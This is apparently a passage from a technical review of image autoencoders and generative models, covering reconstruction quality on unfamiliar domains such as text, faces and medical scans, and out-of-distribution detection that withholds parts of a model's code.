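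### How latent diffusion divides the work

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observe that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive. So they first train an autoencoder to remove that detail, then train a generative model on the autoencoder's codes.

One version of their encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8, so a 256×256 colour image, which has 196,608 pixel values, becomes a 32×32 grid with four numbers at each position, or 4,096 numbers in all. The numbers at each position mainly describe the corresponding part of the image. The 100 numbers in the code of Xiao and colleagues' clothing VAE are not arranged by position in this way.

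The training loss favors reconstructions that match the original, both pixel by pixel and in the features that a pretrained network extracts. It also includes an adversarial term, for which another network is trained to distinguish patches of the reconstruction from patches of real images. The last term is the usual KL penalty on the code, which Rombach and colleagues multiply by about one millionth. The code number that had a penalty of 52 nats in an earlier example would add only 0.00005 to this loss, so the encoder can use very precise codes with almost no penalty.

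With so small a penalty, the codes need not follow the standard Gaussian prior, and a second network has to learn their actual distribution. This diffusion model receives a code $z_t$ to which training has added noise $\varepsilon$, and learns to predict the noise by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big\|^2$$

where $t$ indicates how much noise there is and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, removes it step by step, and passes the resulting code to the decoder.

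Reconstructing an image uses only the autoencoder, not the diffusion model. Rombach and colleagues point out that one autoencoder can serve many diffusion models. If one diffusion model learns the codes of faces and another learns the codes of churches, both from the same autoencoder, they will generate different pictures. Yet an image of a house number will have the same reconstruction error in both systems, so that error gives no information about the distribution that either diffusion model learned.

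Better reconstruction can accompany worse generation, as with the VAEs of Alemi and colleagues. In *Dual-Manifold Variational Autoencoders*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder design, with 32 and 64 numbers at each grid position. They measured both reconstruction and generation with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of classifier features in two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. The 64-number version lowered the FID between originals and reconstructions from 0.26 to 0.17, but raised the FID between real and newly generated images from 10.59 to 17.24 after equal training of the diffusion model.

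### Decibels, and what three images can show

Researchers usually report the reconstruction error of these autoencoders as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB). For brightness values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{mean squared error}}$$

A higher score is better, and every 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. At 20 dB the squared error is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 25 grey levels out of 255. At 30 dB the typical pixel error is about 8 grey levels. Even the all-black program described earlier, whose reconstructions are useless, would score 9.6 dB on MNIST, where its squared error is 0.11.

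Chen and colleagues use three pictures to illustrate how autoencoders trained on ImageNet reconstruct unfamiliar images. One of the autoencoders, RAE, takes its code from a frozen foundation model, a large network pretrained to extract features useful for many tasks. Only RAE's decoder is trained to produce pixels. RAE averaged 16.32 dB on the three pictures. Chen and colleagues' own model, DM-VAE, has a full code and a smaller code computed from it, each with its own decoder. The smaller code averaged 27.19 dB and the full code 30.10 dB, so RAE's squared error was roughly 24 times that of the full code.

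Three images can show that a failure is possible, but they give little evidence of how common it is. If one of them had scored 9 dB lower, the average would have dropped by 3 dB, which is about the gap between DM-VAE's two codes. There is also no comparison with familiar images, so RAE might reconstruct those badly too.

A larger test in the same paper addresses both problems. It measured PSNR on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and on 5,000 drawings of anime faces.

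| Autoencoder | Source of the code | ImageNet (dB) | Anime faces (dB) | Change (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAE | Frozen foundation model | 19.20 | 17.53 | −1.67 |
| RAEv2 | Frozen foundation model | 23.29 | 22.20 | −1.09 |
| VA-VAE | Trained on pixels, aligned with a foundation model | 27.96 | 29.33 | +1.37 |
| SD-VAE | Trained on pixels | 28.59 | 30.19 | +1.60 |
| DM-VAE, 64 channels | Trained on pixels | 30.76 | 32.87 | +2.11 |

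The autoencoders trained on pixels did better on the drawings than on the photographs, presumably because flat areas of colour are easy to reconstruct. Both models with frozen features did worse on the drawings. RAE was 9.4 dB behind SD-VAE on ImageNet and 12.7 dB behind on anime. So only about 3 dB of its deficit on anime, a doubling of the squared error, comes from the images being unfamiliar, and the rest is detail that RAE loses on every kind of picture.

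### Why semantic codes lose detail

A foundation model is trained to learn features that help recognise what an image shows. Recognising a cat does not require the exact position of each whisker, so the features need not record it. *Both Semantics and Reconstruction Matter* (2025) identifies this training objective as a cause of poor detail in reconstructions. It proposes unfreezing the encoder and training it on pixel reconstruction as well, with a second loss that keeps the original features recoverable.

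*VFM-VAE* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the foundation model frozen but takes features from its early and middle layers as well as the last. The early layers retain more fine spatial detail, which the decoder can use.

The anime results also suggest that semantic information in a code does little harm to reconstruction if the encoder can still learn from pixels. VA-VAE pulls its codes towards the features of a foundation model but trains its own encoder. It was only 0.6 dB behind SD-VAE on ImageNet and 0.9 dB behind on anime.

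A frozen encoder may retain more information about an image than its decoder can use. In *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept one encoder fixed and trained decoders on different collections of images. The table gives the FID between originals and reconstructions. YFCC is a varied collection of photographs, and the last column covers images of rendered text.

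| Decoder's training images | Number | ImageNet | YFCC | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.462 | 0.970 | 2.640 |
| Web | 39.3 million | 0.529 | 0.629 | 2.325 |
| Web and synthetic | 64.0 million | 0.437 | 0.683 | 2.406 |
| Web, synthetic and text | 73.0 million | 0.435 | 0.702 | 1.621 |

Training the decoder on fifty times as many general images barely improved its reconstruction of text, but adding nine million images of text improved it substantially. The encoder never changed, so its features must have carried information about the letters that the earlier decoders could not turn into pixels. How well this kind of autoencoder reconstructs images from a new domain depends heavily on whether its decoder was trained on similar images.

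### Eight benchmarks for unseen datasets

*MGVQ* (2025) tests an autoencoder with a discrete code on eight benchmarks it describes as zero-shot, meaning their datasets were not used for training. The encoder outputs 32 numbers at each grid position and splits them into four groups of eight. It replaces each group with the nearest of 8,192 stored vectors, which takes 13 bits to specify. A 512×512 image has 1,024 grid positions, so its code takes 53,248 bits, 118 times fewer than the raw pixels.

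This means the autoencoder cannot reconstruct every possible image. Its decoder can produce at most $2^{53{,}248}$ different pictures of that size, out of $2^{6{,}291{,}456}$ possible ones. Nearly all the possible pictures look like noise, and no training could make such a code reproduce them accurately.

The eight benchmarks cover faces, photographs containing text, video frames and computer-animated scenes, with one video dataset counted twice, at different resolutions. *MGVQ* reports a PSNR between 26.2 and 32.0 dB, which is 0.4 to 2.8 dB higher than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder on every benchmark, but Stable Diffusion's autoencoder had the better FID on five.

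The model was not trained on the test datasets, but its training data covered most of the same subjects. For these tests, that data included a large collection of faces, two of street scenes and several broad collections of photographs. A high score on the faces in CelebA is therefore weaker evidence of generic compression than a high score on digits would be for a model trained only on clothing. The animated scenes are probably the benchmark least like the training data. The model scored 26.8 dB on them, about the same as on two of the real-video datasets.

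### Small text and faces

Letters are a harder test, because an error of a few pixels can change a word. *TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 images with 76,126 pieces of text, and 6,398 images with 17,700 faces. It keeps only text that a recognition program read correctly in the original image. A reconstructed word counts as correct only if the program still reads every letter correctly, including its case. For faces, a recognition network converts the original and the reconstruction into lists of features, and the score is the similarity of the two lists, with 1 for a perfect match.

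The first row of the table shows the results of shrinking the image to 256×256 pixels and enlarging it again without an autoencoder. The column for all words averages the results for small, medium and large text.

| Method | PSNR (dB) | Small words correct | All words correct | Similarity of small faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 27.71 | 86.1% | 93.0% | 0.85 |
| FLUX.1 | 25.50 | 50.7% | 75.9% | 0.52 |
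| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 24.89 | 36.3% | 67.0% | 0.43 |
| SDXL | 22.52 | 6.9% | 34.2% | 0.18 |
| UniTok | 21.15 | 13.5% | 44.6% | 0.15 |

FLUX.1, the best of these autoencoders, made about half of the small words unreadable or wrong. The autoencoder of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, did so to more than nine in ten. PSNR is a poor predictor of these errors. UniTok, which uses a discrete code, has a lower PSNR than SDXL's autoencoder but preserves twice as many small words.

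Higher resolution helps because each letter covers more grid positions. At 1024×1024 pixels, FLUX.1 preserved 83.7% of small words, compared with 95.2% when the images were only resized. Wu and colleagues note that most of the models improved at this resolution without being trained on it.

### Medical images

Researchers have started to use general-purpose autoencoders on medical scans, which look very different from everyday photographs. *SD-FSMIS* (2026) passed abdominal scans through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and measured a reconstruction quality of 34.2 dB on magnetic resonance images and 27.5 dB on CT images. *UniMedVL* (2025) applied the FLUX autoencoder to eight kinds of medical image, including X-rays, ultrasound and microscope images of tissue, and judged the results good enough to use the autoencoder without medical training.

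These averages can hide the errors that matter to a doctor. If a 512×512-pixel scan contains a 10×10-pixel lesion that differs from its surroundings by 0.2 in brightness, erasing the lesion would add only 0.000015 to the mean squared error. If the error was 0.0005 before, the PSNR would fall by 0.13 dB. *UniMedVL* shows examples in which small lesions survive, but a few examples cannot establish how often others disappear. The adversarial loss adds to the risk because it rewards plausible texture even when that texture is incorrect.

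*Foundation VAEs for 3D CT Reconstruction, Augmentation, and Generation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for reusing autoencoders trained on ordinary video. It argues that reconstruction training mostly does not depend on what the images show, because the training rewards preserving local shape and texture. But the analysis assumes that reconstruction keeps the structures relevant to the medical task stable, and one would need to test whether a given autoencoder does this for small lesions.

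### Broad training data or architecture

If broad training data explained the success on unseen domains, adding images from a domain should help a lot. Wu and colleagues tested this by training discrete-code autoencoders on ImageNet, either alone or with 230,000 extra text-rich images. They also compared two grid sizes. The table gives the share of all words read correctly.

| Reduction of each side | ImageNet | ImageNet and text |
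|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 8 times | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The extra text added at most 1.5 percentage points, while the finer grid, with four times as many positions, added about 23. In this experiment, the capacity of the code mattered far more than familiarity with text.

*ROAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet, yet it preserved 69.0% of small words on TokBench, compared with 52.1% for FLUX.1 and 67.3% for its successor, FLUX.2. It was also the best or joint best on faces. Its grid stores 32,768 numbers for a 256×256 image, four times as many as VA-VAE, which preserved only 7.1% of small words. The autoencoder was also trained to keep a foundation model's features predictable from noisy versions of the code. The results again suggest that semantic information does not prevent accurate reconstruction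 when the encoder can learn from pixels.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Tong and colleagues, who found that text images helped greatly. Text images made up a similar share of the training data in both experiments, at 12% and 15%, but Tong and colleagues used about 40 times as many. The measures also differ, since FID does not measure whether a word is readable. The difference in encoders may matter most, because an encoder trained on pixels can store the strokes of a letter directly, whereas a decoder attached to frozen semantic features has to learn how letters look to redraw them.

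Broad data may still contribute, because ImageNet's photographs cover a thousand categories, and many include people, signs or packaging. None of these experiments trained a large-code autoencoder on a narrow dataset, such as clothing alone, and then tested it on text or scans. Narrow data might be enough when the code is very large, since convolutional networks learned to copy images after training on a single image of a 7. With a smaller code, the network can keep only some details, so the variety of its training images should matter more.

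## Reconstruction when part of the image's code is withheld

An autoencoder with a large code can reconstruct an unfamiliar image because the code holds nearly all the information in it. Withholding part of the code or the image is a more revealing test, because the model must then fill in what is missing using the prior it learned in training.

Suppose a clothing model can complete a picture as a garment or as a 7, and its prior makes the garment a million times as probable. If the full code favours the 7 by a factor of a billion, the 7 ends up a thousand times as probable as the garment. If part of the code is withheld and the rest favours the 7 by a factor of only 100, the garment ends up ten thousand times as probable as the 7. Only the second result reveals that the model was trained on clothing.

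What a model puts in the gap also helps distinguish the two kinds of learning. A model that has learned only how neighbouring pixels relate should continue the nearby edges and smooth patches without forming any particular object, while one that has learned its training distribution should fill the gap with a piece of clothing.

### Redrawing the lower layers of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE divides its code into several layers, $z_1$ to $z_L$. To generate an image, the model starts at the top. It draws $z_L$ from a standard Gaussian, computes from it a distribution for $z_{L-1}$, draws from that, and continues down to $z_1$ and the pixels:

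$$p(x, z) = p(x|z_1)\,p(z_1|z_2)\cdots p(z_{L-1}|z_L)\,p(z_L)$$

The distribution of a layer given the layer above it is a conditional prior. The encoder works in the opposite direction, computing $z_1$ from the image, $z_2$ from $z_1$, and so on.

Havtorn and colleagues trained a model with three such layers on Fashion-MNIST. Its lowest layer has 8 numbers at each position of a 14×14 grid, for a total of 1,568, twice the number of pixels. The two layers above it have only 16 and 8 numbers. The model reconstructs handwritten digits about as well as garments, which is not very surprising because the lowest layer is so large.

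They then withheld the lowest $k$ layers of the code:

1. Encode the image, but keep only the layers above layer $k$.
2. Draw new values for layer $k$ from its conditional prior, then for the layer below it, and so on down to $z_1$.
3. Decode the result into an image.

Redrawing more layers made the reconstructed digits look more like clothing. Garments also lost some detail, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images became clearer.

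BIVA, a deeper hierarchical VAE trained on CelebA, also shifted its reconstructions towards common training images. As more layers came from the prior, the sunglasses on one face became ordinary glasses, which are more common in the dataset, and then disappeared. A man with long hair became a woman with long hair.

Havtorn and colleagues trained one model on clothing and another on digits, gave both the same images, and correlated their features layer by layer to find out which layers depend on the training data. The correlation was strong in the early layers and fell in the later ones, which fits their view that the lowest layers learn generic features. However, a network's first features stay close to the pixels whatever its weights are, so some of the early agreement may not come from learning. A comparison with untrained networks would show how much does.

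### The cost of withholding a layer

The ordinary ELBO hardly registers the upper layers. Its code cost is a sum over all the numbers in the code, and in the clothing model 98% of them belong to the lowest layer. Havtorn and colleagues therefore used another lower bound on the log-likelihood, which takes only the upper layers from the encoder. With two layers, multiplying and dividing by $q(z_2|x)$ gives

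$$\log p(x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z_2|x)\,p(z_1|z_2)}\left[\frac{p(x|z_1)\,p(z_2)}{q(z_2|x)}\right]$$

The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside gives a lower bound. For any number of layers, it is

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k} = \mathbb{E}_{p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)}\left[\log \frac{p(x|z)\,p(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}|x)}\right]$$

With $k = 0$ this is the ordinary ELBO. The redrawn layers add nothing to the code length because they are sampled from their own prior, but the decoder then has to reconstruct the image from values that were not chosen to fit it.

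The table converts the clothing model's averages into bits per image. The totals are far below Glow's because this model treats every pixel as either black or white.

| Layers redrawn | Clothing | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 329 | 249 |
| Lowest | 373 | 471 |
| Lowest two | 454 | 691 |

With the full code, a digit takes fewer bits than a garment, as it does in most of the models discussed earlier. Redrawing the lowest layer adds 44 bits to a garment but over 220 to a digit. The upper layers describe a garment, but not a digit, well enough for the prior to fill in most of the rest.

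Havtorn and colleagues use this increase as their score for detecting unfamiliar images. They call it a likelihood ratio, $LLR^{>k} = \mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^{>k}$. Each bound equals $\log p(x)$ minus the divergence between the codes it uses and the codes that would truly explain the image. Subtracting one bound from the other cancels $\log p(x)$:

$$LLR^{>k} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_{\le k}|z_{>k})\,q(z_{>k}|x)\,\big\|\,p(z|x)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\big\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

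The score therefore leaves out the likelihood, which favours simple images, and mainly measures how badly the redrawn codes fit the image. Averaging over many sampled codes in the first bound shrinks the second term towards zero.

| Training dataset | Unseen dataset | AUROC, ELBO | AUROC, $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.268 | 0.712 | 0.986 |
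| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.690 | 0.844 | 0.974 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.083 | 0.693 | 0.811 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.746 | 0.939 |

BIVA raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 0.891. On new pictures of clothing, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.488, so it does not flag images merely because they were missing from the training set.

The results are somewhat optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues report the value of $k$ that worked best on each unseen dataset, and a user would not have those images in advance. They propose that the user compute the score for every $k$ and choose the score that differs most from its usual values on familiar data. They also expect the score to fail when two datasets differ only in low-level statistics, since it relies on a difference in the kind of object.

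### Dividing the code among the layers

The test works only if the upper layers hold enough information to describe a familiar image. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, varied how a three-layer model divides a fixed budget $b$. Each layer is $r$ times the size of the one below it, so with $N$ layers the size of layer $i$ is

$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{i-1}}{1-r^N}$$

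With $b = 32$ and $r = 0.5$, the sizes round to 18, 9 and 5. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood ratio.

| $r$ | Sizes, clothing model | MNIST | Sizes, CIFAR-10 model | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28, 3, 1 | 0.715 | 202, 20, 2 | 0.310 | 0.704 |
| 0.25 | 24, 6, 2 | 0.858 | 170, 43, 11 | 0.880 | 0.965 |
| 0.5 | 18, 9, 5 | 0.880 | 128, 64, 32 | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| 0.75 | 14, 10, 8 | 0.948 | 97, 73, 54 | 0.846 | 0.858 |

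The best ratio was 0.75 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 for MNIST and 0.25 for CIFAR-10. At 0.1, the top layer of the CIFAR-10 model has only two numbers, and when only that layer came from the image, even the reconstructions of familiar photographs were uninformative. Williamson and colleagues estimated how much information the top layer carries about an image. On CIFAR-10, this estimate kept rising as the ratio increased past 0.25, while detection got worse, so a top layer can also carry too much information for good detection.

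The gain over the original design is modest. On clothing, the AUROC was 0.948 with the best ratio and 0.917 with the sizes Havtorn and colleagues chose (8, 16 and 8). For CIFAR-10, their sizes correspond to the row for 0.5, and the difference of 0.007 on SVHN is far smaller than the variation between runs. The budget may not be fixed. If the lowest layer has the same 14×14 grid as in the original model, a size of 28 means 5,488 numbers and a size of 14 means 2,744, so the ratio would change the total size of the code as well as its division among the layers.

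### Redrawing part of a flow's code

A flow recovers every image from its full code, but part of the code can be replaced before the flow is inverted. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a RealNVP trained on CelebA. They encoded 32×32 images of faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. In each code, they replaced the values corresponding to a central 10×10 square with new ones drawn from the Gaussian prior, kept the other 90%, and inverted the flow.

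The flow reproduced the image outside the square almost unchanged. Inside the square, it generated part of a face, even when the surrounding image showed a house number or a vehicle, and the face partly matched the background.

A flow that had learned only to predict pixels from their neighbours would probably continue the background into the square. This RealNVP drew faces there, which shows that it also learned what its training images depict, even though it assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CelebA. Knowledge of faces may account for only a small share of the bits in an image and still determine what the flow draws when part of the code is withheld. However, the evidence is only a few pictures, with no measure of how often a face appeared.

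### Shifting a flow's code

Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, alter the whole code slightly instead of replacing part of it. They deliberately enlarge Glow's rounding errors, which already tend to be larger on unfamiliar images.

Like typical samples from the Gaussian prior, the codes of familiar images should have a length close to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Before inverting the flow, Osada and colleagues change the length of each code $z$ by $\lambda\,\xi(z)$, where

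$$\xi(z) = -\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\|z\| - \sqrt{d}\big)\left(\frac{\|z\| - \sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^2$$

This shortens codes that are too long and lengthens codes that are too short. For a flow trained on TinyImageNet, $\sqrt{d}$ is 110.85 and $\lambda$ is 100. The median code length of a CelebA face was 116.81, which gives a shift of 0.29. A code one unit too long would shift by 0.008. The inverse turns the larger shift into a larger reconstruction error.

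| Training dataset | Unseen dataset | AUROC, rounding error | AUROC, with the shift | AUROC, code length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.925 | 0.936 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0.842 |
| TinyImageNet | CelebA | 0.467 | 0.956 | 0.975 |
| TinyImageNet | Bedrooms | 0.620 | 0.990 | 0.988 |

Across all tests, including those with noise and with images altered to fool a classifier, the shift raised the average AUROC from 0.949 to 0.963 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.799 to 0.974 on TinyImageNet. An ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error gave an average AUROC of 0.662 on CIFAR-10 and 0.460 on TinyImageNet.

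The last column of the table suggests that the improvement on TinyImageNet comes mostly from the length of the code, which separates faces and bedrooms from familiar images even without reconstruction. The shift carries that information into the reconstruction error. The rounding error seems to contribute more on CIFAR-10 and on the altered images, some of which have codes of ordinary length.

Osada and colleagues made a flow's reconstruction error informative, but their method does not require the flow to supply missing content. It shows that unfamiliar images have unusual codes or unstable inverses, but not what the flow has learned about objects. They did not test SVHN, where Behrmann and colleagues found that Glow's rounding errors were no larger than on CIFAR-10. The shift might still help on SVHN, because the codes flows give to simple images tend to be closer to zero.

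### Recovering an image from a fifth of the measurements

Asim and colleagues withheld information about the image itself. In a smaller version of their experiment with random weighted sums, they used a Glow model trained on 64×64 faces and recorded 2,500 sums of each test image's 12,288 pixel values, about 20% as many sums as pixel values. They then searched for a code whose decoded image matched the sums, starting at the all-zero code and moving in small steps. Among the images that match, this search favours one whose code is close to zero, which usually has a high likelihood.

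For a linear flow they proved how the error depends on what the model has learned. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$ be the factors by which the model stretches the Gaussian in different directions to produce images. With $m$ measurements, the expected squared error satisfies

$$\sum_{i>m} \sigma_i^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 \;\le\; m \sum_{i>m-2} \sigma_i^2$$

If images vary strongly in a few directions and barely in the others, the sums are small and a few measurements are enough. If all the factors are equal, the model does not favour any image over another, and 2,500 measurements leave at least 80% of the squared variation unexplained. An untrained Glow, which only rotates and rescales the colour channels, should come close to the second case, so good recovery in this test must depend heavily on training.

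Asim and colleagues also tested Glow, trained on faces, on pictures of a car, a house door and butterfly wings. It recovered them better than LASSO, a standard method that assumes an image is a sum of a few simple wave patterns. Asim and colleagues concluded that the flow had at least partly learned "something more general about natural images", such as smooth regions that end in sharp edges. This is direct evidence of generic knowledge, although it rests on a handful of examples. The search became unstable for images to which the flow gave very low likelihoods.

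Hiding a region of the picture instead changed the result. Glow filled in missing parts of faces sensibly, including faces from outside the training data, but its completions of houses, doors and butterfly wings were worse.

Asim and colleagues explain the difference by the kinds of wrong images that also fit the data in each task. Every random sum involves all the pixels, so most wrong images that fit the sums look like static. The flow needs only generic knowledge to rank the true picture above them. When a whole region is missing, many smooth, natural-looking completions fit equally well, and choosing the right one requires knowledge of doors or wings, which a model trained on faces lacks. The same flow can therefore appear to have learned natural images in general or faces in particular, depending on which information the test withholds.

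### Restoring a noisy image with a diffusion model

With a diffusion model, the experimenter can vary how much is withheld without training a new network, by changing how much Gaussian noise is added to the image before the model removes it. Light noise leaves most of the image intact. More noise leaves less of it, until at full noise nothing remains and the model generates a new picture.

*Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* restored every test image from 100 noise levels. It compared each result with the original by squared error and by the features of AlexNet, an image classifier, then standardised the scores on familiar images and averaged them. The table compares this method with restoration from a single noise level and with a plain autoencoder, both scored by squared error alone.

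| Training dataset | Unseen images | AUROC, autoencoder | AUROC, one noise level | AUROC, 100 noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.750 | 0.918 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.685 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Upside-down Fashion-MNIST | 0.590 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| CelebA | Upside-down CelebA | 0.532 | 0.781 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.632 |

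The AlexNet features may explain part of the jump on SVHN, because they add what another network learned in training. But squared error alone reached 0.810 and 0.781 for upside-down clothing and faces at a single noise level, so the features cannot explain those results.

The rows for upside-down images are the most informative. Turning an image upside down doesn't change its colours, smoothness or amount of detail, so a generic compressor should handle both versions about equally well. Glow's likelihoods barely distinguished the two, with an AUROC of 0.555 for clothing and 0.579 for faces. The diffusion models restored upright images better, so they had learned how garments and faces are usually oriented. The effect was weak on CIFAR-10, perhaps because its objects appear in more varied positions.

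Restoration can fail to distinguish out-of-distribution images, just as ordinary reconstruction can. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) gave images of house numbers to a diffusion model trained on CelebA. The model restored them plausibly at several noise levels, and its squared errors on the house numbers overlapped heavily with those on CelebA.

They also derived when the order reverses. Let $D_p$ be the ideal denoiser for familiar images and $D_q$ the ideal denoiser for the unfamiliar ones. The average error of $D_p$ on unfamiliar images minus its average error on familiar ones is

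$$\Delta = \big(V_q - V_p\big) + \mathbb{E}_q\,\|D_p - D_q\|^2$$

where $V_p$ and $V_q$ are the errors that remain when each kind of image has its own ideal denoiser. The last term is the price of using the wrong denoiser and is never negative. If the unfamiliar images are much easier to denoise, the first difference is negative and can outweigh it.

For example, suppose that each image is a single number drawn from a distribution with mean 0. The standard deviation is 1 for familiar images, 0.1 for unfamiliar ones and 1 for the noise. The ideal denoiser for familiar images halves its input. Its mean squared error is 0.50 on familiar images and 0.25 on unfamiliar ones. In the formula, $V_q - V_p$ is −0.49 and the mismatch adds 0.24, which gives the difference of −0.25. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore restore the unfamiliar images better, because they vary less.

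Javid and colleagues therefore combine the restoration error with a measure of how much the network's internal features change when the noisy image changes slightly. Across 12 pairs of datasets, this combination had an average AUROC about 6 percentage points higher than the strongest earlier methods.

### How much to withhold

When too little of the code is withheld, the test only repeats ordinary reconstruction. One example is BIVA, a model with ten layers of code trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives its bits per dimension when the lowest layers come from the prior.

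| Layers redrawn | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 | 2.35 |
| Lowest | 8.74 | 6.62 |
| Lowest two | 19.7 | 25.1 |
| Lowest three | 37.3 | 59.0 |

With one layer redrawn, a house number needs 4.3 bits per dimension and a familiar photograph needs 5.3, so the unfamiliar images still score better. With two layers redrawn, the order reverses, and the house number needs 22.8 bits while the photograph needs 16.2. Even the photograph then takes more than twice the 8 bits per dimension of raw storage. The prior no longer restores the particular picture, and only the comparison between the datasets remains useful.

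Withholding the entire code can bring the original problem back. Suppose a model ignores its input and returns a random image resembling its training data, and that pixels in both familiar and returned images vary independently around a mean of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected squared error per pixel is then 0.125 for a familiar image and 0.0625 for a uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5, because only the returned pixels vary in the second case. The grey image has half the error, although the model used no information from either image.

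The best amount of noise depends on how the datasets differ. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that diffusion models settle an image's overall structure at high noise and fill in the details at low noise. Its familiar and unfamiliar images are all satellite photographs, so it looks for differences at low noise. A 7 and a shirt would need more noise, because they differ in overall shape, which light noise would leave intact.

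Using several noise levels avoids having to guess a single suitable one. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which applies the same test to the states and actions of reinforcement-learning systems, also recommends several levels over a fixed one. Another option is to choose the levels using only familiar images. Javid and colleagues measure their sensitivity signal at low and intermediate noise, because high noise obscures the structure of the input. They then keep the levels at which the signal varies least across familiar images.

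The same balance applies when a flow removes noise from a photograph. When Asim and colleagues set the penalty on codes far from zero too low, the noise remained, and when they set it too high, the result no longer matched the photograph. At a suitable setting, which they found by comparing results with clean originals, Glow beat BM3D, an established denoising method, by almost 2 dB on familiar faces. Researchers can tune a test of what a model has learned in the same way, using held-out images of the training type, before they show the model unfamiliar images.

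## Detecting unfamiliar images when reconstruction error fails

Many anomaly detectors built on autoencoders encode and decode the whole input, then flag it as anomalous if the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. They miss any unfamiliar input that the model reconstructs well, which can have serious consequences in uses such as medical diagnosis and video surveillance.

### An assumption and its first counterexample

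*Anomaly scores for generative models* (2019) gives the usual justification for using reconstruction error to detect anomalies. Training data lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all possible inputs, and the network learns to reproduce points on that surface. Anomalies supposedly lie elsewhere, so the network should reproduce them badly. But the network may also accurately reproduce inputs far from the training data, as PCA does with the point (100, 100).

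An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, applied the same assumption to VAEs. They replaced the squared error with a score that takes the decoder's own uncertainty into account. Their decoder outputs a mean $\hat\mu$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ for every pixel, and the score averages over $L$ codes drawn from the encoder:

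$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p(x\,|\,\hat\mu_l, \hat\sigma_l)$$

One anomaly score estimates the reconstruction term in the ELBO, and a low value signals an anomaly. An error of 0.1 in a pixel's brightness lowers the score by 2 nats if the decoder's predicted standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ is 0.05 but by only 0.125 nats if $\hat\sigma$ is 0.2, so errors count less where the decoder is uncertain.

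An and Cho tested it by training on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. The AUROC was 0.917 for unseen zeros but only 0.136 for unseen ones. This means that when an unseen 1 was paired with a familiar digit, the VAE scored the 1 as more normal about 86% of the time. On ones, a plain autoencoder scored 0.135 and PCA scored 0.205. An and Cho attributed the VAE's result to its having learned the vertical stroke from other digits, such as 4, 7 and 9. A 1 is also easy to reconstruct because it has few bright pixels, and the experiment did not correct for that.

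### Systems that still use the alarm

The assumption remains in use in robotics. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, worked on a robot that plans with a world model, a network that predicts what each action will do. Such predictions become unreliable in situations that the training data did not cover. They therefore trained a VAE on the same data and let its reconstruction error steer the planner away from unfamiliar states. The planner chooses the sequence of actions with the lowest cost

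$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r(z_i)$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r(z_i)$ is the reconstruction error of predicted state $z_i$, and $w$ is a weight.

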